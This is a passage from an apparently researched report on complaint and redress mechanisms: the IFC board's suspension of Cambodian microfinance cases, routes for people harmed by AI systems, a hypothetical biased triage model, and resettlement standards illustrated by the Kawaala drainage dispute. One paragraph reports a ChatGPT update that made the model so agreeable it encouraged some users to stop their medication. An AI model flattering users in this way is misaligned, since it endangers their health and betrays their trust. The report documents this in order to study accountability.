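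CAO (2026) published the full decision on 6 July. The board had ordered CAO to suspend all open cases on consumer protection in microfinance, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda, and to accept no new ones until the board had discussed the policy. CAO was to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they would accept the same help without an investigation. The board deferred the question of whether IFC's framework should cover consumer protection until the framework's coming revision. The bar on new complaints is therefore formally temporary, but it has no end date.

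CAO's director general, Janine Ferretti, resigned on 25 June. In *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (2026), she gave no detailed reasons but linked her resignation to the board's decision. More than 60 organisations and experts called the decision a dangerous precedent, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). Arna Hartmann, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University and has worked with development banks on accountability, told ICIJ that suspending cases in this way was unheard of.

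In the board's defence, someone has to make the final decision on what a policy means, and the board had approved this one. A complaint office that could extend the rules by interpretation might hold IFC to duties it had never accepted. But the board could have disagreed with CAO about this case and still let the other ten continue. It could also have given reasons, which would have helped later complainants judge what the rules cover. CAO's policy required an action plan to correct the violations, as civil society groups noted in an objection published by Both ENDS. The special plan is an exception to that procedure, so the next borrower who loses a farm has no claim to the same treatment.

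The plan may still help the 18, although easier loan terms will not return land they have already sold. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes the plan as support for using complaint procedures that already exist in Cambodia. Some of the borrowers had told CAO that complaining to their lenders led to more threats, but two of the national bodies, the Financial Consumer Center and the national mediation service, did not exist when the borrowers first complained. The centre, which IFC helped to set up, received 276 complaints between January and September 2025 and resolved 81 percent of them, according to IFC.

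### When the product itself does the harm

A dam harms people mostly through its construction and operation, not through the electricity it sells. With a loan or an AI model, the product itself can harm the person who receives it. If IFC's reading prevails, lenders' safeguards would be least useful for the kind of harm that AI deployment is most likely to cause.

Suppose IFC invests in a lender that uses an AI model to decide whom to lend to. If a borrower spends the loan on a pump that drains a neighbour's well, the neighbour is part of the surrounding community and could complain to CAO. But if the model offers the borrower a loan that it should have predicted would end in default, CAO could not consider the borrower's complaint under IFC's reading. Nor could it consider a complaint from someone who became seriously ill after following a medical chatbot's advice, unless IFC adopted the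 other banks' exception for product safety. A job applicant rejected by a model is not the product's customer, but is hardly part of its "surrounding community" either.

The Equator Principles guidance on data centres similarly distinguishes a campus from the models it runs. CAO's reading, by contrast, would require IFC to consider any social risk of a product that IFC had not expressly excluded, and that would include most of the harms people fear from AI.

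IFC argues that other rules should protect customers. Those rules might be just as strict on paper, but a borrower cannot ask CAO whether IFC has followed them. Moving a harm from one policy to another can therefore leave the duty in place but remove the only independent check on it.

The ordinary procedure continued for physical projects. On 10 July, CAO announced that the board had approved an action plan after an investigation of the Karot hydropower project in Pakistan.

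### When the bank has sold or was never the direct lender

A development bank may have no influence left by the time a complaint succeeds. In the Philippines, communities near coal plants sought a remedy through IFC's investment in a commercial bank that had financed the plants. IFC sold its last shares in the bank in 2025, and the communities were still waiting for a remedy in October 2026, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation. Once a shareholder has sold its shares, it can no longer press the company's managers to act or threaten to sell. CAO can keep an existing case open after IFC leaves, but it accepts new complaints then only in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time.

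The UN human rights office recommended in 2022 that banks plan a responsible exit, including checking for unresolved harm before they sell. A bank could, for instance, put part of the sale price into a fund for people with open complaints. If it sold shares for $50 million while a $2 million claim was pending, holding back the $2 million would cost it little and would give the claimants something to negotiate over. Early investors in an AI company could create the same problem by selling their shares when it lists on a stock exchange, before anyone knows whether its models have caused harm.

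Money can also reach a project through so many intermediaries that nobody accepts responsibility for it. CAO investigated IFC's investment in ABBank because of the bank's link to the Lower Sesan 2 dam in Cambodia. In November 2024 it found that IFC had not checked the bank properly and that communities had suffered harm, including to their livelihoods and important cultural sites. IFC replied that it could offer no action specific to the project because neither the dam nor EVNI, a company involved in it, had received IFC financing. An AI developer could give a similar answer about a deployer that obtained the developer's model through a reseller.

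Joint lending creates another gap. Under recent agreements between the World Bank and other development banks, some projects financed by two banks follow only one bank's standards, and people can complain only to that bank's office. This spares the borrower from following two sets of rules. The advocates writing in TriplePundit object to this because the offices give complainants different rights. They also report that in early 2026 the board approved a hydroelectric project in Bhutan, financed by both the public and private arms of the World Bank Group, on terms that removed local communities' access to CAO. The communities can presumably still go to the Inspection Panel.

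### One complaint office for the World Bank Group

On 8 June 2026, two weeks before the Cambodian decision, the Group's boards voted to combine the Inspection Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and CAO into a single Independent Accountability Mechanism. The World Bank (2026) said the merger would make the process simpler and clearer for complainants. The new office will investigate compliance, mediate disputes and give advice, and will report to the boards instead of management.

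A single office should be easier to find, particularly for people who do not know which part of the Group financed a nearby project. The benefit for cases involving both the public and private arms may be small, because such cases are few. The task force that advised the boards found only one joint mediation since 2021, over the Nachtigal hydropower project in Cameroon.

The boards promised that non-regression would guide the new office's policy, meaning it should not be weaker than the existing policies. They also promised that the merger would not affect any active or pending case. The suspension of ten CAO cases later that month was a separate decision, but it gave complainants good reason to doubt how much such promises protect them. Critics already had doubts about the merger. The boards had released the task force's final report only after the vote, and the law professor Danny Bradlow,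 quoted by Bretton Woods Project, warned that the compliance unit will be independent only if the board appoints it and management has no say in its work.

More than 50 civil society groups asked the boards to include them in choosing the new head, as CAO's policy had required for its own director. On 4 November the boards appointed Um Woo-chong, who takes office on 18 January 2027 (Choi, 2026, *World Bank taps 2nd Korean vice president*). Um joined the Asian Development Bank in 1993 and was its managing director general from 2021 to 2024. This experience should help Um deal with a bank's management, but complainants might have preferred someone who had worked at a bank for less time.

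In December 2026 the three old offices still operated under their existing rules. An acting director general had led CAO since Ferretti's departure. In July the boards had named an acting head of the Dispute Resolution Service (World Bank Accountability Mechanism, *Designation of Acting Head of the World Bank Dispute Resolution Service*, 2026). The new office's policy was still in preparation in October.

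The non-regression pledge covers the complaint procedure, but the Cambodian borrowers lost their case over the scope of IFC's social and environmental rules. The Heinrich Böll Foundation points out that the revision of those rules will determine what the new office can examine. If IFC excludes consumer protection from them, a future borrower in the same position would still have no grounds for a complaint, even if the boards kept every procedural right that complainants have now.

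## Complaint mechanisms for harm from AI systems

Most people harmed by an AI system have no development bank to complain to. As of late 2026, they can turn to regulators, government offices, courts and the companies themselves, but few of these routes lead to compensation.

| Route | Who may complain | About what | Who investigates | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under the EU's AI Act | Any person or organisation | A suspected breach of the Act | A national regulator or the EU's AI Office | Changes to the system, its withdrawal or a fine |
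| Request for an explanation under the AI Act | Someone subject to a decision made with a high-risk system | That decision | Nobody; the deployer must answer | An explanation |
| Data protection complaint in the EU | Someone whose data a company uses, or a group acting for them | Misuse of data, including major decisions by an algorithm alone | A data protection authority | Changes, a ban on using the data or a fine |
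| OECD National Contact Point | Any interested person or organisation, from any country | A multinational's breach of the OECD's guidelines | A government office in one of 52 countries | Mediation and recommendations, neither binding |
| Court | Someone with a legal claim, sometimes a group | A breach of the law | The parties, who present evidence to a judge | Compensation, disclosure or an order to stop |
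| Company channel | Usually users | Whatever the company accepts | The company | Whatever the company offers |

### Complaints under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on sale. The authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to compensation.

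The European Commission's AI Office handles complaints about most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and about those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle the rest. A user harmed by ChatGPT would complain to the AI Office, but a customer harmed by a bank's chatbot built on the same OpenAI model would complain to a national regulator. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, complainants must identify themselves, and the AI Office needs their agreement to refer a complaint to a national authority.

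The public cannot use this tool to complain that a developer has neglected its duties for general-purpose models, such as assessing large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build products on those models. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that such a company must give its name when it complains about its supplier, and that the supplier can read the file. People who work with a developer can report it anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. All three routes were available by August 2026 and have little track record yet.

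Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* explains that the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is likely to have limited practical impact, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one. The delay to the Act's high-risk rules may also make the right of little use until December 2027.

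### Three complaints about Uber

Drivers who lost access to Uber's app have tried three of these routes. Their cases show what each route can achieve, although the software involved was not frontier AI.

In 2020 a French human rights association complained to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's main European office is in the Netherlands. Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) explains that EU law does not let companies leave decisions that significantly affect someone's life to an algorithm alone. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings, all without human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million,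 after two smaller fines from the same complaint.

Uber denies ever permanently removing drivers by automated decision and calls the fine disproportionate. According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million*, Uber said it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine goes to the Dutch state, so drivers who want compensation must claim it separately.

Two other drivers, from Britain and Portugal, went to court for information about their dismissal. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human reviews were only symbolic, and that trade secrets did not justify withholding an explanation (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*). Uber did not fully comply, and a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber must pay €584,000 for failure to comply*.

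A transport workers' union took the third route in April 2021, when it complained about Uber to the Dutch National Contact Point, one of the offices that governments run to promote the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Mediation never began because the union and Uber could not agree on its terms. The OECD reports that in May 2025 the Contact Point found that Uber's deactivation practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and complaint handling. The Contact Point could only recommend changes, but the complaint also covered drivers in countries such as India, Nigeria and Costa Rica, whom European data protection law may not help.

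Contact Points are slow, and they are harder for individuals to use than for organisations. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) reports 120 new complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record. Of the cases closed that year, Contact Points had accepted 86 percent of those from non-governmental organisations but 39 percent of those from individuals. Concluded cases took an average of 29 months. Contact Points followed up on their recommendations in only six cases, and found that the company had fully carried them out in two. The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI gives Contact Points a detailed standard for judging AI companies.

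Courts can award compensation, and suing over software in the EU is about to become easier. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) describes a new product liability directive that covers software and does not require the injured person to prove carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach had caused the harm.

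### Complaints to and about developers

A complaint about ChatGPT led to changes in how OpenAI trains its models. In April 2023, Canada's privacy commissioner began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had used someone's personal information without consent. PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* reports that the commissioner closed the complaint a month later and opened a broader investigation, which three provincial regulators joined.

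The regulators published their findings in May 2026. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI had collected too much personal information without valid consent, and had not given everyone an effective way to see, correct or delete it. OpenAI retired the models concerned, began masking personal details in training data and promised quarterly progress reports. The federal commissioner considered the matter conditionally resolved. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators did not, because OpenAI still lacked consent under their laws to use scraped data. The remedies applied to the public as a whole, and the regulators announced no payment to the person who first complained.

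Developers' complaint channels can be narrow. The form on OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* page takes requests for model documentation and complaints about copyright, and directs reports of security incidents elsewhere. It has no category for someone whose job application an employer rejected using an OpenAI model. Deployers may not welcome complaints. Pi and Proctor report that when a user described troubling advice from a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, an executive at the charity accused the user of lying and later retracted the accusation.

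### Meta's Oversight Board

The nearest corporate equivalent of a development bank's complaint office is Meta's Oversight Board, which was announced in 2018 and began work in 2020. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one, and the Board selects which appeals to hear. According to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Board tests Meta's decisions against the company's own policies, values and human rights commitments. It can therefore apply a broader set of standards than CAO, which can test IFC only against IFC's policies.

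The Oversight Board's decision about a post binds Meta, but its recommendations for changing the rules do not. According to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the share implemented at about 75 percent. This is a respectable record, though the percentage counts minor recommendations the same as major ones.

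Some Oversight Board cases now involve AI. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. The Board could not order compensation for the politician and had no power over the company whose software made the video. Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years* reports that the Board has begun to look at account bans as well as posts, and has held early talks with other technology companies.

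Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. A $30 million contribution in 2024 was meant to fund the Board through 2027 (Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025)). In 2026 Meta added $13 million to extend this through 2028. But TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) reports that Meta had already cut the Board's funding that year and may stop paying after 2028. The trust prevents Meta from suddenly withdrawing money over an unwelcome decision, but Meta can still gradually reduce its contributions.

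### Three proposals

Most complaint offices deal with one case at a time. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first published June 2025) proposes collecting many small reports and looking for patterns. Anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when they revealed a problem. The administrator could be the developer, a deployer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

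American health agencies already analyze reports of vaccine side effects collectively. A single report of heart inflammation after a Covid vaccination proves little, but analyzing many reports helped show that the added risk was confined to younger men. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in the regulator's complaint database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from it.

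Social media sometimes serves as an unplanned complaint mechanism. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on Twitter, and OpenAI reversed the update after about a week. A fault that affected only a small group might not have attracted as much attention.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may not report, or may submit false reports to manipulate the results. A developer that runs the scheme can ignore what it learns or keep it secret. An outsider that runs it can publicise the problem but cannot fix the AI system, and often depends on grants that run out.

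Pi and Proctor focus on how a harmed person gets a remedy. That person has to discover that AI was involved, find the right body to complain to, gather evidence, and then accept the decision or appeal. Many people never start this process. Pittsburgh used a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public learned of it.

To help with the later steps, Pi and Proctor favour an AI ombudsman, an idea from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The ombudsman would settle disputes without a lawsuit, direct people to the right regulator and tell the government what kinds of harm people report. For harm that is visible only across a group, Pi and Proctor recommend lawsuits by approved organisations and collective settlements that people can choose to join. They cite the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because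 of their age, though each rejection looked isolated. They would also judge explanations by whether people can use them to find errors and challenge decisions, rather than by whether people say they understand them.

The third proposal, from *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026), is a permanent international mechanism for documenting harm from AI. The United Nations already has a scientific panel on AI, but scientists work carefully, and local people often notice harm first. Unions, journalists and community groups would record cases using shared standards and send their evidence to international bodies through formal channels. This need not require a new institution, because UN human rights bodies already receive evidence and make recommendations. The mechanism could alert governments to a harm before researchers agreed on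 it, but Venturini and Meira do not propose that it decide individual claims.

### A triage model and a developer's complaint office

Suppose a regional health service uses an AI triage system to decide which emergency patients need to see a doctor. A contractor built the system on a large developer's frontier model. Of 100,000 patients a year, 4,000 speak a minority language. The system wrongly sends home 5 percent of these patients (200 people) and 1 percent of the other 96,000 (960 people). The overall error rate is under 1.2 percent, so the health service sees no problem. Suppose also that the developer has a complaint office that follows CAO's procedure.

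One of the 200 is a woman whose appendix bursts the next day. She may blame the nurse who relayed the decision, because nobody told her about the model. The AI Act classes emergency triage as high-risk, so an EU health service would have to tell her about the model once the Act's delayed rules apply. Until then, she may not get past Pi and Proctor's first step. Aggregated reporting could help even if patients know nothing about AI, because the health service could ask everyone it sent home whether they later needed treatment.

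The reports would need careful interpretation, because some groups may report errors less often than others. Suppose one in ten of the other patients who experience an error reports it, but only one in 20 of the minority-language patients does, perhaps because the form is not in their language. The health service would then receive 96 reports from the first group and ten from the second. Per patient, the minority would seem to experience 2.5 times as many errors, when the true figure is five times. That difference would still be visible, but a smaller one could disappear.

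If the woman does learn about the model, the developer's office must decide whether her complaint is eligible. She is not the developer's customer, and the contractor might not disclose whose model it uses. The office would have to accept complaints from anyone the model affects, and the developer would have to require its customers to disclose that they use its model. An ombudsman with legal powers could find out whose model the contractor uses without the developer's help.

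Mediation may be the most useful stage. The health service could provide interpreters, stop using the model for minority-language patients and recall those it had recently sent home, all before anyone established who was at fault. A collective settlement could cover patients who had not complained. But the developer cannot do these things itself, and its office could not make the health service or the contractor take part.

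If mediation fails, the office investigates whether the developer followed its own policies, but those policies may include no equivalent of the Performance Standards. The developer may have published rules for its customers and a plan for catastrophic risks without promising that its model works equally well in every language. If its rules require a clinician to check each decision and the health service skipped the check, the health service broke the rules. The office might have to clear the developer, much as IFC's board found no breach in the Cambodian case.

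None of the three proposals provides the missing policy. The developer could adopt the OECD's guidance as its standard, or promise to test medical uses in every language that a customer's patients commonly speak. Aggregated reporting partly avoids the problem because it can reveal a pattern of harm without anyone having to find a breach.

The investigators also need evidence. They could take 500 stored messages from minority-language patients, translate them and run them through the same version of the model. If the model sent home 60 patients based on the original messages but only 35 based on the translations, language would probably explain much of the difference. But the health service holds the logs, which are confidential medical records, and the developer may have retired that version of the model. The same delayed rules will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months,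 which is too short if a complaint takes a year to reach the investigators. A contract could require the health service to keep the logs longer and share them with the office after removing names. If the health service ran the reporting scheme, it could match reports to its own logs.

Even if the office finds the developer at fault, it can only recommend a remedy unless the developer agreed in advance to be bound by its decision. The woman might do better to sue, or to complain to a data protection authority if the nurse approved whatever the model recommended. Venturini and Meira's mechanism would not pay her hospital bill. But if patients' groups in three countries documented the same failure in the same model, the mechanism could show that the problem was not just one careless health service.

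### Who would pay for the office and protect it

A developer that pays for its own complaint office can withdraw the money, as Meta may. Charities are not a reliable substitute. Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a once-praised tool for auditing Uber that no longer exists. Venturini and Meira call for sustainable, independent support for the groups that document harm, but do not say who would fund it.

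There is a good case for funding such groups even where an official office exists. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a crude averaging formula to claim about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 welfare recipients. According to the human rights group ICAAD, government lawyers had warned of the problem before the scheme launched in 2015, but it ended only in 2019, after a legal aid organisation challenged it in court.

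A compulsory levy would be a safer source of funding than voluntary payments. British financial firms fund the Financial Ombudsman Service through a levy and case fees, and its decisions bind the firm if the customer accepts them. If AI developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.05 percent would raise $50 million a year, almost four times Meta's latest payment to the Oversight Board. Only a government could impose the levy, and it could also give an AI ombudsman the power to obtain logs from deployers.

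The office would need protection from the companies it investigates and from the government that set it up. The law could give its head a single fixed term and bar anyone outside the office from suspending its cases, as IFC's board suspended CAO's. Complainants need protection too, because the woman with the burst appendix may still depend on the same hospital, and a nurse who supports her could lose their job. The office could keep their names from the health service, or let a patients' group complain on their behalf, as the French association did for Uber's drivers.

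## Resettlement standards: requirements and record

A complaint office may find that someone deserves a remedy but not know how to make up for the loss. Lenders have set out how to do this in most detail for people who lose land. PS5, the Performance Standard on land acquisition and involuntary resettlement, requires companies to restore these people's livelihoods to at least their former level. Most of the evidence suggests that resettlement programmes rarely achieve this.

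### What PS5 requires

PS5 covers physical displacement, in which people lose their homes or have to move, and economic displacement, in which they lose assets they depend on for their livelihood, or access to those assets. A family can suffer both, or only one, as when it keeps its house but loses its fields.

PS5 covers displacement only when the project causes it by acquiring land or restricting how people use land and natural resources. It applies when a government expropriates a farm, when a farmer sells because refusing would lead to expropriation, and when a project closes off pasture or fishing grounds. It does not apply to a sale the owner was free to refuse, or to lost income where the project has not changed how the affected people use land.

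Suppose a shopkeeper just outside the reservoir loses most of her customers when the valley's residents are resettled. She keeps her shop and her land, so PS5 does not cover her loss, although she may lose more income than a farmer who gives up one field. A worker who loses a job to AI would be in much the same position. PS1 requires the company to assess the shopkeeper's loss but has no rules comparable to PS5's for restoring her income.

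When PS5 does apply, the company must first consider designs that would displace fewer people. If some displacement is unavoidable, it takes a census of who lives in the area, what they own and how they make a living. It also sets a cut-off date, unless the government has its own procedure. The company owes nothing to people who move in after that date, as long as it made the date public. This discourages people from moving in to claim compensation, but an error in the census can exclude families who have lived there for decades.

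What people receive depends partly on their legal claim to the land. Those with title, or with a claim that national law could recognise, such as customary tenure, can get replacement property or cash. Those with no such claim are not paid for the land, but the company must still pay for their houses and crops and help them restore their livelihoods. If they have to move, it must also offer them housing with legal protection against eviction at will.

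The company must pay full replacement cost, which IFC defines as market value plus transaction costs, with no deduction for the age of a building. Market value here means the amount needed to replace the asset with a similar one. The company must normally make the money available before it takes the land. It should first offer farmers equally productive land, because cash is suitable only in some cases, for example when the project takes a small part of a farm or when plenty of other land is for sale. The company must also support people until their incomes recover.

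Finally, outside specialists may carry out a completion audit, in which they compare the results with the plan and decide whether monitoring can end. Under PS5, an audit may be necessary depending on how large or complex the displacement is.

### One household in the valley

Consider a family that the reservoir will displace. It farms 1.5 hectares, which bring in $1,200 a year, and catches fish worth another $300. Before the dam was announced, land in the area sold for $4,000 a hectare. The family's 20-year-old house would sell for $2,000, but a new one of the same size costs $5,000 to build.

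If the company pays what the family could have sold its property for, the family gets $8,000: $6,000 for the land and $2,000 for the house. But hundreds of displaced families are now looking for farms, and the price of land has risen to $5,000 a hectare. After building a house and paying $500 in fees, the family has $2,500 left, enough for half a hectare.

Replacement cost is $13,000: $7,500 for land at the new price, $5,000 for the house and $500 for the fees. The family can then buy as much land as it had before. It will still be poorer at first, because new fields yield only half as much in the first year, and will remain poorer if the new site has no river. Under PS5 the company must also cover the first year's shortfall and find the family another way to earn the $300, perhaps from a fish pond or a part-time job.

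| | Sale value only | Replacement cost only | Replacement cost and livelihood support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for house, land and fees | $8,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Land the family can buy | 0.5 hectares | 1.5 hectares | 1.5 hectares |
| Income in the first year | $200 | $600 | $1,500, including $900 in support |
| Income in later years | $400 | $1,200 | $1,500 |

The last column assumes that the new land is as fertile as the old and that the pond or job works out. If either assumption fails, the company can pay every dollar it promised and still leave the family worse off.

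### Cernea's eight risks

Michael Cernea, a sociologist who helped to write the World Bank's 1980 resettlement policy, spent decades studying how displacement makes people poor. In the 1990s he set out a model with eight risks:

- **Landlessness:** people lose the land they farm.
- **Joblessness:** labourers, shopkeepers and craftsmen lose their work.
- **Homelessness:** people lose their houses and may never get adequate new ones.
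- **Marginalisation:** families drop in wealth and status, and newcomers may get little respect in the place they move to.
- **Food insecurity:** people grow less food and cannot afford to buy enough.
- **Illness and death:** crowding, bad water and stress make people sick.
- **Loss of common property:** people lose forests, pasture and fishing grounds that nobody owned individually.
- **Social disarticulation:** neighbours and relatives who lent money or minded children end up living far apart.

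Cernea intended the model for planning as well as diagnosis. Each risk has a corresponding task, such as finding new land, creating jobs or moving neighbours together. A planner can check a resettlement budget against these tasks, and a budget that only compensates people for land and houses omits most of them.

Cernea gives several reasons not to rely on cash. Officials tend to undervalue what people own and to leave out things without a price, such as the family's fishing. Payments often arrive late, after land prices have risen. Even correct compensation can at best return people to where they started, and by then they have usually missed years of growth. People stop improving their houses and fields once they know a dam is coming. If incomes elsewhere rise by 3 percent a year, a family earning $1,500 would otherwise have reached about $2,000 after ten years, so getting back to $1,500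 leaves it about a quarter poorer.

Cernea therefore wanted projects to compensate displaced people and also invest in them, using project earnings such as a share of a dam's electricity revenue. PS5 acknowledges that cash alone is "frequently insufficient to restore livelihoods" and requires the company to offer displaced people opportunities to benefit from the project, but it does not require a share of the revenue.

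The anthropologist Chris de Wet doubted that more money and better planning would be enough. In *Development-Induced Displacement* (2006) he argued that resettlement is inherently complex, because it changes people's homes, work and social lives all at once, on a timetable set by engineers. If he is right, even a well-funded programme will often fail, and the best protection is to displace fewer people. This is compatible with Cernea's model, since avoiding displacement removes all eight risks, but Cernea was more hopeful about what planners can repair.

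### How displaced people have fared

The World Commission on Dams, an independent body that the World Bank and the conservation union IUCN helped set up, estimated in 2000 that large dams had physically displaced 40 to 80 million people. The range is wide because many governments kept poor records. The estimate leaves out people downstream who kept their homes but lost fish or farmland.

For *The Future of Large Dams* (2005), Thayer Scudder, an anthropologist who served on the commission, worked with John Gay to survey what happened to such people at 50 dams around the world. They found enough evidence on living standards for 44. Most resettled people became worse off at 36 dams, regained their former standard of living at five and improved on it at three. So resettlement met what is now PS5's minimum at only eight of the 44. The dams were not a random sample, and researchers may be more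 likely to study the disasters. But the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for half of all dams to meet the minimum.

Planners have also undercounted the people their projects displace. A 1994 World Bank review led by Cernea found that the Bank's projects would displace 47 percent more people than the original plans had stated. If a company budgets $14,000 for each of 1,000 families but displaces 1,470, it has about $9,500 for each.

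In March 2015 the World Bank published the results of internal reviews covering two decades of resettlement. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, said the findings caused him "deep concern". The Bank admitted that it had not supervised resettlement well enough, had not made sure that borrowers carried out their plans, and had often failed to track what happened to people. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the reviewers found that in 60 percent of sampled cases staff had not documented how people fared after losing their land or homes.

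The consortium and its media partners published their own count a month later. They estimated from the Bank's records that projects it financed between 2004 and 2013 had physically or economically displaced 3.4 million people. This figure includes people who lost a strip of farmland as well as people who lost everything, so it is a better measure of how many people needed protection than of how many became poor.

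This evidence shows that restoring livelihoods is hard even for an institution that has had a policy on it since 1980, but it does not test PS5 directly. Many of the dams Scudder studied are older than any lender's safeguards, and the Bank's 2015 reviews concerned loans to governments under a separate policy. No survey of similar breadth seems to have followed people displaced under PS5, so recent evidence comes mostly from individual cases.

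### The Kawaala drainage channel

Kampala, Uganda's capital, floods often, and the World Bank lent the government $175 million for roads and drainage there. The Kampala Capital City Authority ran the project, which included widening 1.5 kilometres of the Lubigi drainage channel below a bridge in the Kawaala neighbourhood. The Bank's resettlement policy for governments applied instead of PS5, but it had the same main elements, including a census, a cut-off date, compensation at replacement cost and the restoration of livelihoods.

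The city's 2017 resettlement plan had a cut-off date of 30 November 2016 and listed nobody along this stretch. On 3 December 2020, residents received notices giving them 28 days to remove illegal structures. According to Witness Radio Uganda's *Request for Inspection by the World Bank Inspection Panel* (2021), city officials, the contractor's employees and armed police arrived at about six the next morning and began evicting people, destroying homes and crops until local leaders stopped them. Witness Radio helped 107 residents ask a court to halt the evictions.

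The city then surveyed the area for a supplementary resettlement plan. Residents complained that armed police accompanied the surveyors, that officials gave them compensation figures without explaining the calculation, and that they had to sign English documents many of them could not read. The original plan had allowed four months for displaying valuations and checking who was entitled to payment, but in Kawaala the city scheduled one week for answering questions and another for verifying ownership and telling people what they would get. Witness Radio Uganda also alleged that officials had asked people to leave first and wait for their money.

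In June 2021 the residents complained to the Inspection Panel. The World Bank's *Management Response to Request for Inspection Panel Review* (2021) disputed their account. It attributed the notices to separate campaigns to protect wetlands and enforce building rules, and denied that anyone had been evicted or any property destroyed under the project. It cited satellite images showing that the land was empty when the city wrote its plan, and concluded that all 155 people now affected had arrived later. By its count, only 23 of them had buildings in the channel's path, and the rest had vegetable gardens. The city would compensate them anyway, to keep good relations and avoid delay.

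The dispute over the cut-off date determined whether residents were entitled to compensation or could receive it only as a favour. The Inspection Panel's *Report and Recommendation on a Request for Inspection* (2021) describes interviews with more than 20 residents, 13 of whom said they had lived there since before the date, two of them since 1964. Residents also produced land agreements and evidence of rent payments, some from the 1990s. Accountability Counsel (2021), which advised the residents along with Witness Radio, argued that the date did not meet the Bank's requirements and could not bind the residents. The Panel, which could not visit because of the pandemic, found the evidence conflicting and recommended a full investigation.

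That investigation never took place because the residents and the city chose mediation, in the first case for the Bank's new Dispute Resolution Service. Mediation had advantages for the residents, since an investigation might have found fault with the Bank without getting anyone a higher price for their land. Over 18 months, the two sides marked out the channel and the affected plots together and brought in an independent expert on land values. In May 2023 they agreed on new land rates that allowed for the years since the first valuation. The city applied these rates to everyone whose land it had taken along the channel, including people it had already paid.

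The city promised to pay by 30 June 2023 but twice asked for more time. Accountability Counsel's *One Year Later, Justice is Delayed* (2024) reported that some people were still waiting a year after the agreement. The World Bank Dispute Resolution Service's *Follow-up Report* (2025) attributes the delays to missing documents and staff turnover. By May 2025, nearly four years after the complaint, the service had confirmed every payment except one, which depended on the outcome of an ownership dispute. The city paid 143 people in all. The amounts are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with the cost of replacement land.

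Restoring livelihoods went less well. During the mediation, the city held three information sessions, with visits to urban farming plots and talks on getting loans. Accountability Counsel's *Response by Advisers of Project Affected Peoples to the DRS Follow-Up Report* (2025) states that the final agreement left out interim commitments on livelihoods and that no programme followed. The mediators say the agreement incorporated a record of those commitments, but several residents also told them that the process should have done more to restore livelihoods. The advisers add that dirty water still floods homes and farms and the project remains unfinished.

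The two accounts also differ on how freely people agreed. According to the Inspection Panel (2023), 15 elected representatives and more than 100 other residents signed. The advisers say that security officials attended the signing, and that residents learned that day that each had to sign to receive anything. They had also heard that nobody could take unresolved issues to the Panel after an agreement. A resident who wanted both the money and a livelihood programme therefore had good reason to settle for the money.

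The Bank's mediation rules allow people to accept less than the resettlement policy would have given them. *How the World Bank’s Dispute Resolution Services Should Benefit Affected Persons* (2024) points out that an early version of the rules required agreements to be consistent with the Bank's policies, while the final version refers only to domestic and international law. The final version respects people's freedom to make a deal, but those who have lived under threat of eviction for two years are in a weak position to hold out for a better one.

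### Whether the standard itself is at fault

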